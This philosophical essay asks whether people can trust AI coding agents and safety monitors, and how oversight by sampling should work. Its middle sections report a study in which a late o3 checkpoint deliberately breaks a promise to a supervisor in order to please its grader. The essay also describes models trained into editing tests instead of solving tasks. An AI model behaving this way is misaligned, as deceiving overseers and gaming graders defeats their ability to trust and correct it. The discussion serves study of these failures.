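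In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) think that accounts based on goodwill or character are too closely modelled on human beings. People ask whether a particular self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no, even if no car has goodwill.

Simion and Kelp also consider extending Hawley's account to AI. A program that looks for cancer might have "commitments" in the sense that its designers meant it to work in a certain way. But if bad design left it unable to recognise the simplest tumours, it would still meet its commitments by working as designed, although it is surely supposed to recognise simple tumours. Hawley also counts as trustworthy anyone who avoids unfulfilled commitments, which people can do by taking on very few. Simion and Kelp reply that a self-driving car that would never commit to taking you anywhere would not be trustworthy.

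On their own account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Its *design function* is what its designers intended it to do. It may also have an *etiological function*, which comes from the history of things of its kind. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the creatures that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist. Knives have the function of cutting partly for a similar reason and partly because their makers intended it. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. The cancer program that can't recognise simple tumours works as designed but still malfunctions, because recognising tumours is part of why such programs still exist.

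This account is useful because it allows that the monitor can work as designed and still fail at what people use monitors for. This would happen if its developers designed it only to notice changes that disable security tests, and it did not flag a change that sends salary data abroad. The account also separates trustworthiness from plain reliability, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable in its way but does not do what thermometers are for.

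Coding agents have only a short history, and it isn't obvious which of their effects explains why they still exist. Customers may keep using them because they write good code, or because their code passes the tests and looks good, and each explanation gives the agents a different function. Simion and Kelp could answer that only a real benefit to the user counts, but then someone has to say what that benefit is before anyone can say what the agents' obligations are.

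The other difficulty is that something can fall short of the standard its function sets without wronging anyone. A blunt knife doesn't cut as it should, but it hasn't wronged the cook. If trust involves the possibility of betrayal, as Baier thought, Simion and Kelp have described something less than trust. On Philip Nickel's recent account, as Viehoff describes it, people expect the system to serve its purpose but blame its designer if it doesn't. Simion and Kelp can also reply that requiring the possibility of betrayal treats trust between people as the model for all trust, which they dispute.

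### Thin and thick agency

Some also dispute the claim that AI lacks what trust expects. Jones held that only things with wills can have goodwill, but allowed for trust in "artificial" agents as well as natural ones, and counted firms as having wills. Since a firm has no feelings of its own, Jones's condition seems weaker than Ryan's demand for conscious feeling. Ryan could answer that a firm consists of people who do have feelings, and that trusting the firm may just be a complicated way of trusting them.

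*Intentional machines* (2022), a defence of trust in medical AI, appeals to "technically mediated intentions" that are manifest in AI systems. If these are the designers' intentions, which the machine carries out, an opponent can reply that they only support trust in the designers. Ryan accepts that people can trust developers and companies, and gives the example of eBay users, who trust the company and its staff to treat them fairly but only rely on its website and algorithms. To show that people can trust the machine itself, a defender would need to show that the intentions belong to the machine.

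Part of the disagreement arises because the software industry and philosophers use "agent" differently. *Thin agency*, the capacity to pursue goals, plan and adjust to results, is enough for the industry's sense. *Thick agency* also includes caring about things and being answerable to others. Viehoff observes that some writers call an algorithm an agent because it reliably produces outputs from inputs, which is much less than most accounts of trust require.

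The coding agents of 2026 clearly have thin agency, and they do a wider range of work than the systems Ryan had in mind in 2020. Ryan discussed only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. The payroll agent doesn't fit the description of narrow AI well, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. Ryan's conclusion may still be true of the agent, but it needs a new argument.

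It is much less clear that these agents have thick agency, which, unlike thin agency, requires feeling and answerability. An agent may write that it is sorry for deleting a table, but it learned to write by imitating people who often were sorry, so the apology is weak evidence that anything matters to it. It can meet some demands of answerability by giving reasons for what it did and correcting it, but it can't compensate anyone. A system could therefore have some of what thick agency involves without the rest. The part that would help the engineer most is a stable concern for the interests of the people who depend on the system, whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can look for that concern in a model's behaviour.

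### The motives that training may give a model

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could score well by trying to do what its developers want or by trying to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

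Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. They define it as how far a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI, count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. A payroll agent with this tendency might therefore write whatever the company's monitor would approve.

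To tell the two kinds of model apart, they set the grader's wishes against someone else's and changed what the model believed about both. They did this in three steps:

- They used a language model to generate a large body of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another party prefers the opposite. Each party's preference took up about 4,600 documents.
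- They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
- They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared what they wrote.

Suppose G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks in place of single ones. R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) is how often the first copy's code has the feature, and R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f) is how often the second copy's does. The gap is

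R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The other party is included because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. Højmark and colleagues taught the preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

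The other party was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. The features were matters of style with no right answer. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version being weakly trained and the original model already leaning towards the grader.

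They then tested four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. All came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. The gap between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was pronounced on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

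They also tested honesty. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
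|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's behaviour changed by 16 percentage points and the late checkpoint's by 78. The pattern was similar in another test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would still fail unfinished work. It called its own plan "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it. This is a problem for the view that AI systems are too simple to have commitments, because the model seems to have been able to represent a promise as binding and still break it. The transcript doesn't settle whether the promise gave the model a commitment in Hawley's sense, since a con man can also describe accurately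 what he is doing.

Models that had learned to cheat favoured the grader more strongly. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one matter of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original version of the first model to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in the second model.

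The evidence is limited because the trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and the released o3 had further training. The extra training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. Differences between the documents could also favour one party, although that would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

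Later models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside its model Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when nothing in the prompt or the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it.

These results count against Hatherley's claim that AI systems have no motivation, at least if "motivation" means a tendency that explains behaviour across different tasks, but they don't make the systems easier to trust. The late checkpoint resembles Potter's employer, who behaves well as long as he expects sanctions. On Baier's account, such a motive supports reliance but not trust. Even Hawley, who doesn't care why people keep their commitments, would find it hard to call the late checkpoint trustworthy, because whether it kept its commitments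 depended heavily on which documents it had learned from.

### What would count as goodwill in a system

A functional counterpart of goodwill would have to affect a system's behaviour as goodwill affects a person's. At a minimum, the system would have to act in the interests of the people who depend on it, including interests that nobody had listed in its instructions, whether or not it predicted that anyone would check.

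Suppose the company asks its agent to speed up the monthly pay calculation, and the agent finds that removing a rounding check would do this. All the tests would pass and the monitor would flag nothing, but some part-time workers would lose a few pence every month. An agent with the functional counterpart of goodwill would keep the check or mention the problem to the engineer, while an agent that tries to please its grader would have no reason to do either.

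Ryan would say this is an imitation, since an agent could behave this way without feeling anything for the workers. The objection matters if trust requires real care, but it matters less to an engineer wondering what the agent will do in cases she hasn't thought of. The patient with the irritable doctor needs him to keep behaving well when nobody is watching, whether or not he likes her.

Finding out whether a system has this disposition is harder. Ordinary tests are a poor guide, because an agent that serves people's interests and an agent that pleases its grader will both pass them. Suppose the engineer thinks her agent is equally likely to be like the late checkpoint or to keep its promises 90% of the time regardless of the grader, and she then sees it keep one promise. If the agent had learned that the grader rewards honesty, she learns almost nothing, because the late checkpoint would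 have kept the promise 91% of the time. If the agent had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, the late checkpoint would have kept the promise only 13% of the time, so the odds are 0.90 to 0.13, or about 7 to 1, that her agent keeps its promises regardless of the grader.

The most informative tests are therefore those in which the agent expects to lose something by behaving well. An overseer may learn more about a model this way than an employer can learn about a new employee, because an evaluator can copy the model and teach the copies opposite things about what the overseer rewards. The payroll company probably couldn't do this itself, since it would have to retrain the model, which the supplier may not allow. It would need the supplier or an outside evaluator to do the testing.

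A capable model may also recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. It behaved as a well-meaning model would, but for the reason the test was designed to detect. The researchers are unsure whether teaching beliefs through training will keep working, because future models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs. Similarly, Anthropic says the value of its own audits depends on whether the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere.

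The engineer can also estimate how often the agent takes shortcuts like the rounding one, whatever its motives, by reading unflagged changes at random. The agent might, however, behave well because she could read any change. A clean sample would support relying on it while she keeps reading at random, but wouldn't show how it would behave if she stopped.

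## Discretion: relying on a system without checking it

If the engineer stopped reading unflagged changes, she would lose much of her evidence about both systems, but some philosophers would say she had begun to trust them only then. Baier held that trusting people means giving them discretionary powers. We let them decide how best to look after something we care about, and we wait to see how they have done it. The economist Partha Dasgupta made a related point in 1988, that trust matters when people must choose what to do before they can monitor what others do, so it isn't needed when someone approves a worker's every step in advance.

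A system can meet this condition more easily than it can have goodwill or commitments, because the condition mostly concerns the person who trusts. The engineer can leave a monitor unchecked as easily as she can leave a colleague unchecked. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that reliance becomes trust when a person gives up control or stops asking questions, and that people can trust artefacts in this sense.

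### How much checking trust allows

Baier thought trust could survive some checks. People usually trust each other in some matters and check in others, and would usually be foolish not to. Parents with a new babysitter can sensibly arrange to phone during the evening, but a surprise visit would be offensive. A builder may refuse to finish a job if her client questions her every move, because he evidently doubts that she knows her trade. Baier thought the hardest questions were about when to audit, and doubted that anyone could write general rules for it.

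People can also misuse discretion by not using it. Baier gives the examples of a man whose bank has a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday, and a university administration that meets every budget cut by taking an equal share from each department, whatever the departments need. She objects to their predictability, because anyone who wants to advance another's good has to keep thinking about what it requires. Trustworthiness therefore takes more than the mechanical dependability of a "well-programmed robot".

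This is awkward for anyone who hopes to trust a monitor. The payroll company wants its monitor to treat similar changes alike every day. On Baier's view, that regularity is a good reason to rely on the monitor, but it makes the monitor more like the standing order than a thoughtful friend.

### Giving a system authority over a question

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, keeps Baier's idea of discretion but drops the requirement of goodwill. On this account, a user trusts an AI application when her expectations dispose her to let it settle questions that matter to her. These expectations are both predictive, about what the application will do, and normative, about what it should do given its purpose.

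Suppose a clinician used to decide whether frail patients should have a certain treatment from a few measurements and her own observations. Her hospital then adopts software that turns patients' records into a colour-coded risk score, and she now relies mostly on the colour. She has transferred some of her professional authority to the software, even if she can still override it.

On Nickel's account, trust requires both parts. He does not count it as trust when people hand a question over only because they have no better option, or when they expect good performance from something but give it no authority. An engineer who thinks the monitor is poor, but reads only what it flags because she has no time to read more, relies on it without trusting it. Baier's shoppers after the poisonings also rely without trusting.

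The normative expectation resembles the obligations that Simion and Kelp derive from a system's function, but Nickel places the obligation on AI practitioners, meaning the system's developers and deployers. They owe the clinician an application that does its job without undermining fairness or patients' well-being. They take on this obligation when they invite her trust, for example by advertising the application as reliable for the task.

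Nickel leaves open whether trust in the application is trust in these practitioners, but sketches how it could be. The difficulty is that the clinician accepts the application's outputs, not theirs, and good practitioners can build a bad application. Nickel suggests that the practitioners exercise their discretion through the application, much as a composer reaches listeners who may not know the composer's name but still judge the composer through the music. The analogy, which Nickel admits is imperfect, seems weakest for trained models, because nobody at the monitor's developer chose how it would score a particular change to the payroll software in the way a composer chooses notes.

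Nickel gives four questions for judging whether such trust is well placed. They apply to the monitor as follows:

1. *Over what question does the user give the application authority?* The monitor settles whether a change is suspicious enough for a person to read. It does not settle whether the change is correct, though a busy engineer may start to treat its silence as an answer to that too.
2. *Are there good epistemic and pragmatic reasons for doing so?* The main epistemic reason would be that the monitor makes fewer mistakes than the engineer. Pragmatic reasons include lower costs and more consistent decisions. She might judge any single change better than the monitor does and still have good reason to hand the question over, because she cannot judge two hundred a day.
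3. *Are these reasons available to the user?* If the company chose the monitor because of test results that the engineer has never seen, good reasons exist but she does not have them. Nickel also calls trust unsound when an application has a second use that its users don't know about and would not endorse. An example would be managers counting flags to rate their engineers.
4. *Is the authority properly limited in scope?* Nickel warns of function creep, in which people use a tool for a purpose its makers did not intend, and of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own better judgement. A further risk is deskilling. An engineer who reads only ten changes a day may gradually lose the knowledge of the code that she needs to judge those ten.

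### Scores and plans

Whether the monitor can be given discretion depends on what discretion is. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Nickel says a question calls for discretion when people could not settle it with principles formulated beforehand, though they may be able to list the factors to weigh. Ronald Dworkin compared this kind of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, the space that the surrounding rules leave open.

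A program that flags every change to a listed set of files has no discretion in this sense, because the company decided which changes to flag when it wrote the list. A monitor that has learned from examples and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 100 does have discretion, because no one specified in advance how suspicious, for example, a new routine for exporting salary data should look.

Hart's point concerns what people can lay down beforehand, so it still applies to the trained monitor even if the monitor gives the same change the same score every time. A monitor that consistent may count as a fixed rule, but nobody can read the rule off it in advance. The company does keep part of the decision, because it chooses the score above which a change goes to the engineer.

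The coding agent has another kind of latitude. If the engineer asks it to correct a date format, it may edit one file or a library that the tax calculations also use, and it may run all the tests or only some. These choices about how to reach a goal are closer to what Baier meant by letting others decide how to advance our welfare. The monitor makes no such choices. It can't ask the agent what a file is for or hold a change back while it reads the rest of the program, unless its developers make it an agent too.

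So the monitor has discretion in the sense of authority to answer an open question, but not in the sense of freedom to choose the means to an end. This difference affects how the engineer can check each system. She can check the monitor's answer about a change by reading that change. But if she checks only that the agent's date format is now correct, she learns nothing about the choices the agent made to fix it, one of which may have broken the tax calculations.

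### Relying without seeking more information

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines *simple trust* as willingness to rely on something without *control*, that is, without collecting and processing further information about whether it is reliable enough for the task. *Reflective trust* is the belief that it has properties that give one objective reasons to rely on it in this way, and *paradigmatic trust* combines the willingness with the belief. The model applies to both people and AI systems, and it leaves out expectations about what a system ought to do.

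Nickel writes that Ferrario and colleagues later used simple trust to answer Hatherley. After enough trials, a physician has beliefs about how well a medical system performs and what kinds of mistakes it makes. She trusts it if she relies on it the next time without updating those beliefs. Similarly, the engineer might read every change for three months, learn that the monitor misses about one harmful change in ten, and then stop checking.

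Nickel objects that simple trust is in effect an attitude of the clinician towards herself. She has decided to stop checking, and if that was unwise she has only herself to blame. The account therefore leaves out what developers owe to people they have encouraged to stop checking. The objection is strong if an account of trust should explain who may complain after a failure, but weaker if the aim is to predict when someone will stop checking, because that doesn't require a view about who owes what.

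Another weakness of simple trust is that it barely distinguishes a confident engineer from an overworked one. Both willingly rely on the monitor without gathering more information, even though the overworked engineer worries about doing so.

### The unquestioning attitude

The worried engineer doesn't trust the monitor on the account that Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, proposes. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes the approach of Ferrario and colleagues as similar, but Nguyen's version concerns what goes on in someone's mind as well as what information they seek. It has two parts:

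- a first-order disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform
- a second-order disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance

Nguyen models this on Richard Holton's account of resolutions. A person who has resolved to run every morning intends to run, and also intends not to reconsider when the bed is warm. Someone who trusts similarly treats a question as settled, but the question is whether something else will perform. People have limited attention, and they can't plan anything if they keep reconsidering everything they depend on.

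Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use and still cling to the wall, going over the reasons to believe the rope will hold. She relies on the rope to keep her alive, but she doesn't yet trust it. In one training method, novices repeatedly climb a little above their last anchor and jump off until falling bores them. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and can focus on the climb.

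Someone who crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, testing each step, relies on the ground without trusting it. After an earthquake, people still have to walk on the ground, but for a while they cannot take it for granted. Nguyen had a similar experience with other drivers after a head-on car crash. Nguyen relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer drive without questioning whether they were reliable.

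Trust in this sense comes in degrees and can survive some questioning. One uneven paving stone doesn't usually make people doubt the pavement. Trust can also follow from careful investigation. A climber may study a rope's history before deciding to trust it, but deciding to trust it means deciding to stop questioning it.

#### How an object can betray someone

Nguyen accepts Baier's test, that only trust can be betrayed, and argues that our reliance on some objects meets it. People speak of their hands or their memory betraying them, though a memory has no goodwill and makes no promises. They react so sharply because part of how they think and act has failed.

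Nguyen calls the attitude behind this reaction the *integrative stance*. People take it towards their own faculties, fellow members of a team, and things they have made part of their own activity, such as a musical instrument, a wheelchair or a phone. A shelf that collapses under its books is only annoying, because its owner never used it as an extension of herself. Steering that suddenly fails feels much worse. Farmers rely on the weather but seldom feel betrayed by it. Nguyen thinks this is because they never tried to make it part of themselves.

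The monitor fits this account well. When a phone calendar is silent, Nguyen assumes without checking that there is nowhere to be. The engineer can likewise come to assume that there is nothing to read when the monitor is silent. If she then learned that the monitor had missed a data leak for a month, her shock might be like that of someone who finds her memory has been failing.

The coding agent is harder for the engineer to integrate into her own agency. Nguyen suggests that people don't try to integrate the weather or their garden flowers because these plainly have some agency of their own, and a system that picks its own means may seem equally independent. The engineer might still regard the agent as she would a teammate.

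Nguyen does not claim that objects are open to moral criticism, and describes betrayal by objects and betrayal by people as two kinds of the same broader thing. Someone who thinks that betrayal is by definition a wrong can therefore accept everything Nguyen describes and call it alienation, a word Nguyen also uses. Nguyen adds that even if talk of betrayal by the ground is metaphorical, there must be some reason why people use that metaphor after an earthquake. This seems right, and it is enough to show that unquestioning reliance differs from wary reliance, but not that the monitor owed the engineer anything.

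The unquestioning attitude saves effort by removing checks, so it also lets errors through. Nguyen borrows the idea of a *tight linkage* from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tight linkage, one part of a system acts on another part's output without interpreting it. Tight linkages are efficient but fail badly. The payroll company has one wherever an unflagged change goes live automatically.

### Trust as a measure of efficiency

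In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) abandons the view that trust is reliance plus an extra factor. Following the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that varies with how efficiently people rely on something. On this account, whenever people rely on something, they trust it at least a little.

The account starts from *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is correct and one's own judgement when it is not. In Ferrario's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. He is as good as his colleagues at knowing when to follow the system. But he keeps consulting its documentation and interrupting other doctors for second opinions, and he has asked a data engineer to build an interface for examining how it works. His reliance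 is as appropriate as theirs but much less efficient, so he trusts the system less than they do.

A person's trust in a system rises when they put fewer resources into monitoring it or expect to gain more from relying on it. The expected gain depends partly on their confidence that the system will perform. Bob can therefore come to trust the system more even if his hospital requires a fixed series of checks, because he can become surer of the result while the checks take as much work as before. The same would be true of an engineer whose company made her read every change to the salary calculations.

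An advantage of this account is that researchers could measure what it describes. Ferrario suggests comparing a standard system with one that explains its outputs, and recording over time how often users rely on each appropriately and how much they think they need to check it. Explanations might lower trust at first, because people spend time studying them, and raise it later.

If relying on something without checking it counts as trust, then trust no longer marks the distinction Baier drew between trusting and merely relying. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walks, would count as trusting him, and everyone who crosses a bridge without checking it would count as trusting the bridge. Ferrario accepts that trust may matter less in dealings with AI than people had hoped, and that reliance may be the more useful idea.

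A single number for trust can also hide differences between engineers. The overworked engineer does no monitoring, which raises her level of trust, but has little confidence in the system, which lowers it. A colleague who monitors carefully and has high confidence might have the same level for opposite reasons. To predict whether an engineer will notice a problem, one would have to look at monitoring and confidence separately.

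### Trusting and monitoring at once

These accounts all imply some conflict between trust and monitoring, but the two sometimes seem to go together. Suppose you ask a reliable cousin to repaint your fence, and the window above your desk looks out on it. You see everything your cousin does, but you aren't suspicious and would be just as content with the curtains closed. It would be odd to say that seeing the work means you don't trust your cousin.

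None of the four accounts implies that watching your cousin paint the fence shows a lack of trust. You have still left it to your cousin to decide how to paint it, you haven't looked for information about your cousin's reliability, you aren't questioning anything, and watching is no burden to you. Similarly, an engineer who reads all the agent's changes because she wants to learn the new payroll code might trust the agent while she reads.

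The other case is a couple who stay together after one of them has had an affair. The deceived partner can no longer accept assurances, so for a time the other hands over his phone and keeps his receipts. Couples therapists often support such checks if they become less frequent, because regular evidence may be the only way to rebuild trust. The monitoring is meant to reduce risk, yet it seems to help restore trust.

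The four accounts explain this case by what happens over time. On Nguyen's account, the couple resemble the novice climber, who gathers evidence by falling until she no longer needs to think about it. Ferrario says that monitoring lowers trust in the present interaction and may give people reasons to monitor less in later ones. Simple trust returns when the checking stops, and on Nickel's account the deceived partner gradually gives back authority over matters they both care about. So the case shows that monitoring can lead to trust, but it does not quite show that the partner who inspects the receipts trusts the other about them, although she may already trust him about much else.

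Payroll companies could copy this pattern by reading everything at first and then checking less, but behaviour under announced checks can be misleading. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports experiments with repeated games in which one player had to depend on a second. The second player complied when they knew in advance that they would be monitored, and exploited the first when they knew they would not be. The first player mistook this strategic compliance for trustworthiness, and so misplaced their trust once they could no longer monitor.

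The participants were people, but the lesson seems to apply to a coding agent that behaves well to please a grader. The monitor's errors are simpler, as long as the monitor has no similar reason to behave differently when someone is checking.

The accounts differ most over the engineer's possible habits:

| Account of trust | She reads every change | She also reads a random sample of unflagged changes | She reads only flagged changes |
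|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary authority | No trust, because she settles every question herself | Trust about the changes she leaves unread | Trust, unless she only lacks the time to do more |
| Simple trust | No trust | Incomplete trust, because she is still gathering information | Trust |
| Unquestioning attitude | No trust | Trust, if she accepts each silence as it comes | Trust, if she has also stopped worrying |
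| Trust as a degree of efficiency | Low | Higher | Highest, if her confidence is the same |

Everyone agrees that the engineer doesn't trust the monitor if she reads every change to catch mistakes. Sampling is less clear. For Ferrario and colleagues, the engineer who samples is still exercising control, so her trust is at best partial. Nguyen distinguishes questioning something in general from questioning particular instances. A psychologist who studies how unreliable memory is, including her own, still trusts her memory if she goes to the dentist at the time she remembers. Similarly, the engineer can ask every week how often the monitor fails and still trust it when it flags nothing in the change in front of her.

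If anything makes trust and oversight compatible, it is this distinction. It holds only as long as the engineer's question stays general. If the weekly sample turned up several harmful changes and she began to wonder about each silence, she would rightly lose the unquestioning attitude.

### What sampling is worth

If the engineer already knew how often unflagged changes are harmful, and that rate never changed, some checking would not be a sensible compromise between reading everything and reading nothing.

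Let *q* be the share of unflagged changes that are harmful, *L* the loss from a harmful change that goes live, and *c* the cost of reading one. If she reads a random share *s* of the unflagged changes and always recognises harm, the expected cost per unflagged change is

*sc* + (1 − *s*)*qL* = *qL* + *s*(*c* − *qL*).

The cost is linear in *s*, so she should read none of the unflagged changes if *qL* is less than *c*, and all of them if *qL* is greater. If the two are equal, every share has the same cost.

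With the monitor that catches 90% of harmful changes, a reading time of 10 minutes and a loss of 2,400 minutes, *qL* is about 5 minutes. Each change she samples takes 10 minutes to read and saves about 5 on average. Reading 20 a week takes the company about 97 minutes more than it saves, and the only benefit is evidence about *q*, which is worth having because *q* is uncertain and can change.

By reading the flagged changes, the engineer learns how many are false alarms, but not how many harmful changes the monitor missed. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a week, 2% of them harmful, and the number of harmful changes among the flagged ones falls from 18 a week to 15. The monitor may have become worse, catching 75% of the harmful changes instead of 90%. Or it may still catch 90%, and the agent may have improved, so that only about 1.7% of its changes are harmful. She can't tell which happened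 from the flagged changes alone.

Sometimes the agent gets worse and the flags stay the same. Suppose the supplier updates the agent and it begins to make a new kind of mistake that the monitor doesn't detect, so that 2% of unflagged changes are now harmful. Each week there are about 950 unflagged changes, and the company loses 760 hours of work to the harmful ones, while reading all 950 would take 158 hours.

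If the damage stays hidden, as a slow data leak might, the company could go on like this for ten weeks. If the engineer reads a sample of 20 changes a week, she has a 33% chance each week of reading a harmful one, so on average she finds one in about three weeks. If she then starts reading everything, the company saves about 600 hours a week for the remaining seven weeks, or roughly 4,200 hours. A year of sampling takes about 81 hours. On these figures, sampling saves more time than it takes, on average, if the chance of such an update within the year is more than about 2%.

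The real threshold is somewhat higher. Even if the rate of harmful changes stayed the same, she would find one about twice a year and have to read more to learn whether the rate had risen. If damage usually comes to light within days, customers will report it before she finds it by sampling, so sampling is worth much less. The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same however much she reads, which may not hold if the agent expects checks.

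The same example shows the risk of trusting a system in the sense of these accounts. The engineer stopped checking because she had good evidence, but she then got no new evidence, and what she had was about earlier versions of the two systems. Ferrario and colleagues raise a related worry about artefacts that alter themselves. They argue that a program that learns can't be as trustworthy as one that doesn't unless someone sufficiently controls its learning. A person with simple trust in a system doesn't look for the information that would show that something had changed.

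The unquestioning attitude adds a further risk, because its second-order disposition leads people to set aside weak evidence. The engineer might not reconsider after one customer's complaint about a payslip, although it could be the first sign of the new mistake. Nguyen warns that a service such as Google Search can change without its users knowing, and that part of how they think then changes too.

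Ferrario wants reliance to be calibrated, meaning that it should result from the system's actual capabilities, which would exclude reliance based on outdated evidence. But Ferrario also points out that people usually can't tell whether a prediction is accurate when they have to act on it. An engineer who has stopped checking therefore can't tell whether her reliance is still appropriate. Her confidence and her savings on monitoring, and so her level of trust, might stay high long after the monitor's performance no longer justified it.

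One remedy is to check the system at set times and rely on it without question in between. A climber can inspect her rope at the foot of the cliff and then forget about it on the wall, and Baier's parents can enjoy their evening because they have arranged when to phone. From Monday to Thursday, the engineer can accept that no alert means no problem, and then read her sample on Friday. The company could also give the sample to a colleague, so that she has to question the lack of alerts only if he finds something.

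By the same reasoning, the company should read more after an update, because evidence is most useful when something may have changed, and less when neither system has changed for a while. If 2% of unflagged changes became harmful after an update, a sample of 100 in the following week would take about 17 hours to read and have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful change. A small weekly sample would still be useful for catching unannounced changes to the systems or their inputs, such as a supplier replacing a model or a customer sending data of a kind the monitor has never seen.

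## Accountability: who answers when the system fails

Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind the monitor, the new version misses a change that sends salary data to a stranger, and a client's employees find their bank details for sale. They will not be satisfied to learn that the engineer had good evidence for relying on the monitor. They will want someone to explain what happened, take the blame if anyone deserves it, and put things right. Some philosophers think accountability also separates trust from reliance, because we trust only those whom we could hold responsible for letting us down.

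### The accountability view

De Fine Licht and Brülde defend what they call the accountability view of trust. They first consider what a definition of trust is for, such as helping to explain why people cooperate, and then propose eight tests. A definition should fit ordinary usage, draw clear boundaries, reflect why people value trust, be easy to apply, let people compare degrees of trust, be simple, help people make better decisions, and help theories that use it explain more. They accept that perhaps no definition passes all eight.

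Their definition of reliance is broad. A relies on B for some result C when A judges that B makes C more likely, other things being equal. B can be a rope or a government. Trust is a special case, and A trusts B to do C if and only if:

1. A relies on B to do C, believing that B has the competence, the motivation and the opportunity to do it.
2. A judges that B believes itself morally obliged to do C, or responsible for caring about C, and relies on B for that reason.

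The second condition is that A thinks B believes he is responsible. A passenger can trust a taxi driver who dislikes her, as long as she thinks he regards getting her home safely as his responsibility. If she thinks it is his responsibility but that he doesn't see it that way, she doesn't trust him, though she would probably blame him for a crash. De Fine Licht and Brülde use this case against accounts, such as Nickel's from 2007, on which trusting people means ascribing an obligation to them and being ready to blame them.

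On their view, it is fitting to blame the driver if he could have done what the passenger trusted him to do and knew, or should have known, that it was his responsibility. If she only thinks a well-meaning driver is incompetent, she lacks trust in him but doesn't distrust him. People do blame incompetent people who pretended to be competent, because the pretence is irresponsible. This could apply to a supplier that advertises its monitor as catching faults it cannot detect.

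By this definition, the engineer could trust the coding agent if she thought it took its responsibilities seriously and relied on it for that reason. She might well be wrong, since in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 seemed to recognise a promise as binding and broke it anyway. A monitor that returns only a suspicion score gives her no reason to think it has any view of its duties. But the definition also allows trust in organisations. De Fine Licht and Brülde point out that the public blamed the clothing company H&M when its subcontractors exploited their workers, and they think people trust a company when they judge it competent and think it accepts its responsibilities. So an engineer who can't trust the monitor might trust the company that made it.

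### The people who stand behind a product

According to Goldberg, an instrument has no responsibilities, but its designers do, and we hold them to account when it fails. On this view, someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone really feels betrayed by its manufacturer.

Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes such trust as "linear but indirect". It runs from the user through the technology to engineers the user never meets, but who "stand behind" what they made. In 1907 a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed, killing dozens of workers. Much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended a type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, but the public lost confidence in the whole profession. Many newly certified Canadian engineers still pledge awareness of their responsibility to society and receive a ring to remind them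 of it.

After more recent failures, such as Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal and the collapse of a bridge in Genoa, people seem to have lost trust in companies and government oversight bodies as well as, or instead of, engineers. Nickel thinks this is partly because governments and auditors have taken over some of the responsibility for technological risk. *Not someone, but something* (2025) describes a similar spread of responsibility in medical AI, across developers, regulators, institutions and users, and it is unclear who is ultimately accountable.

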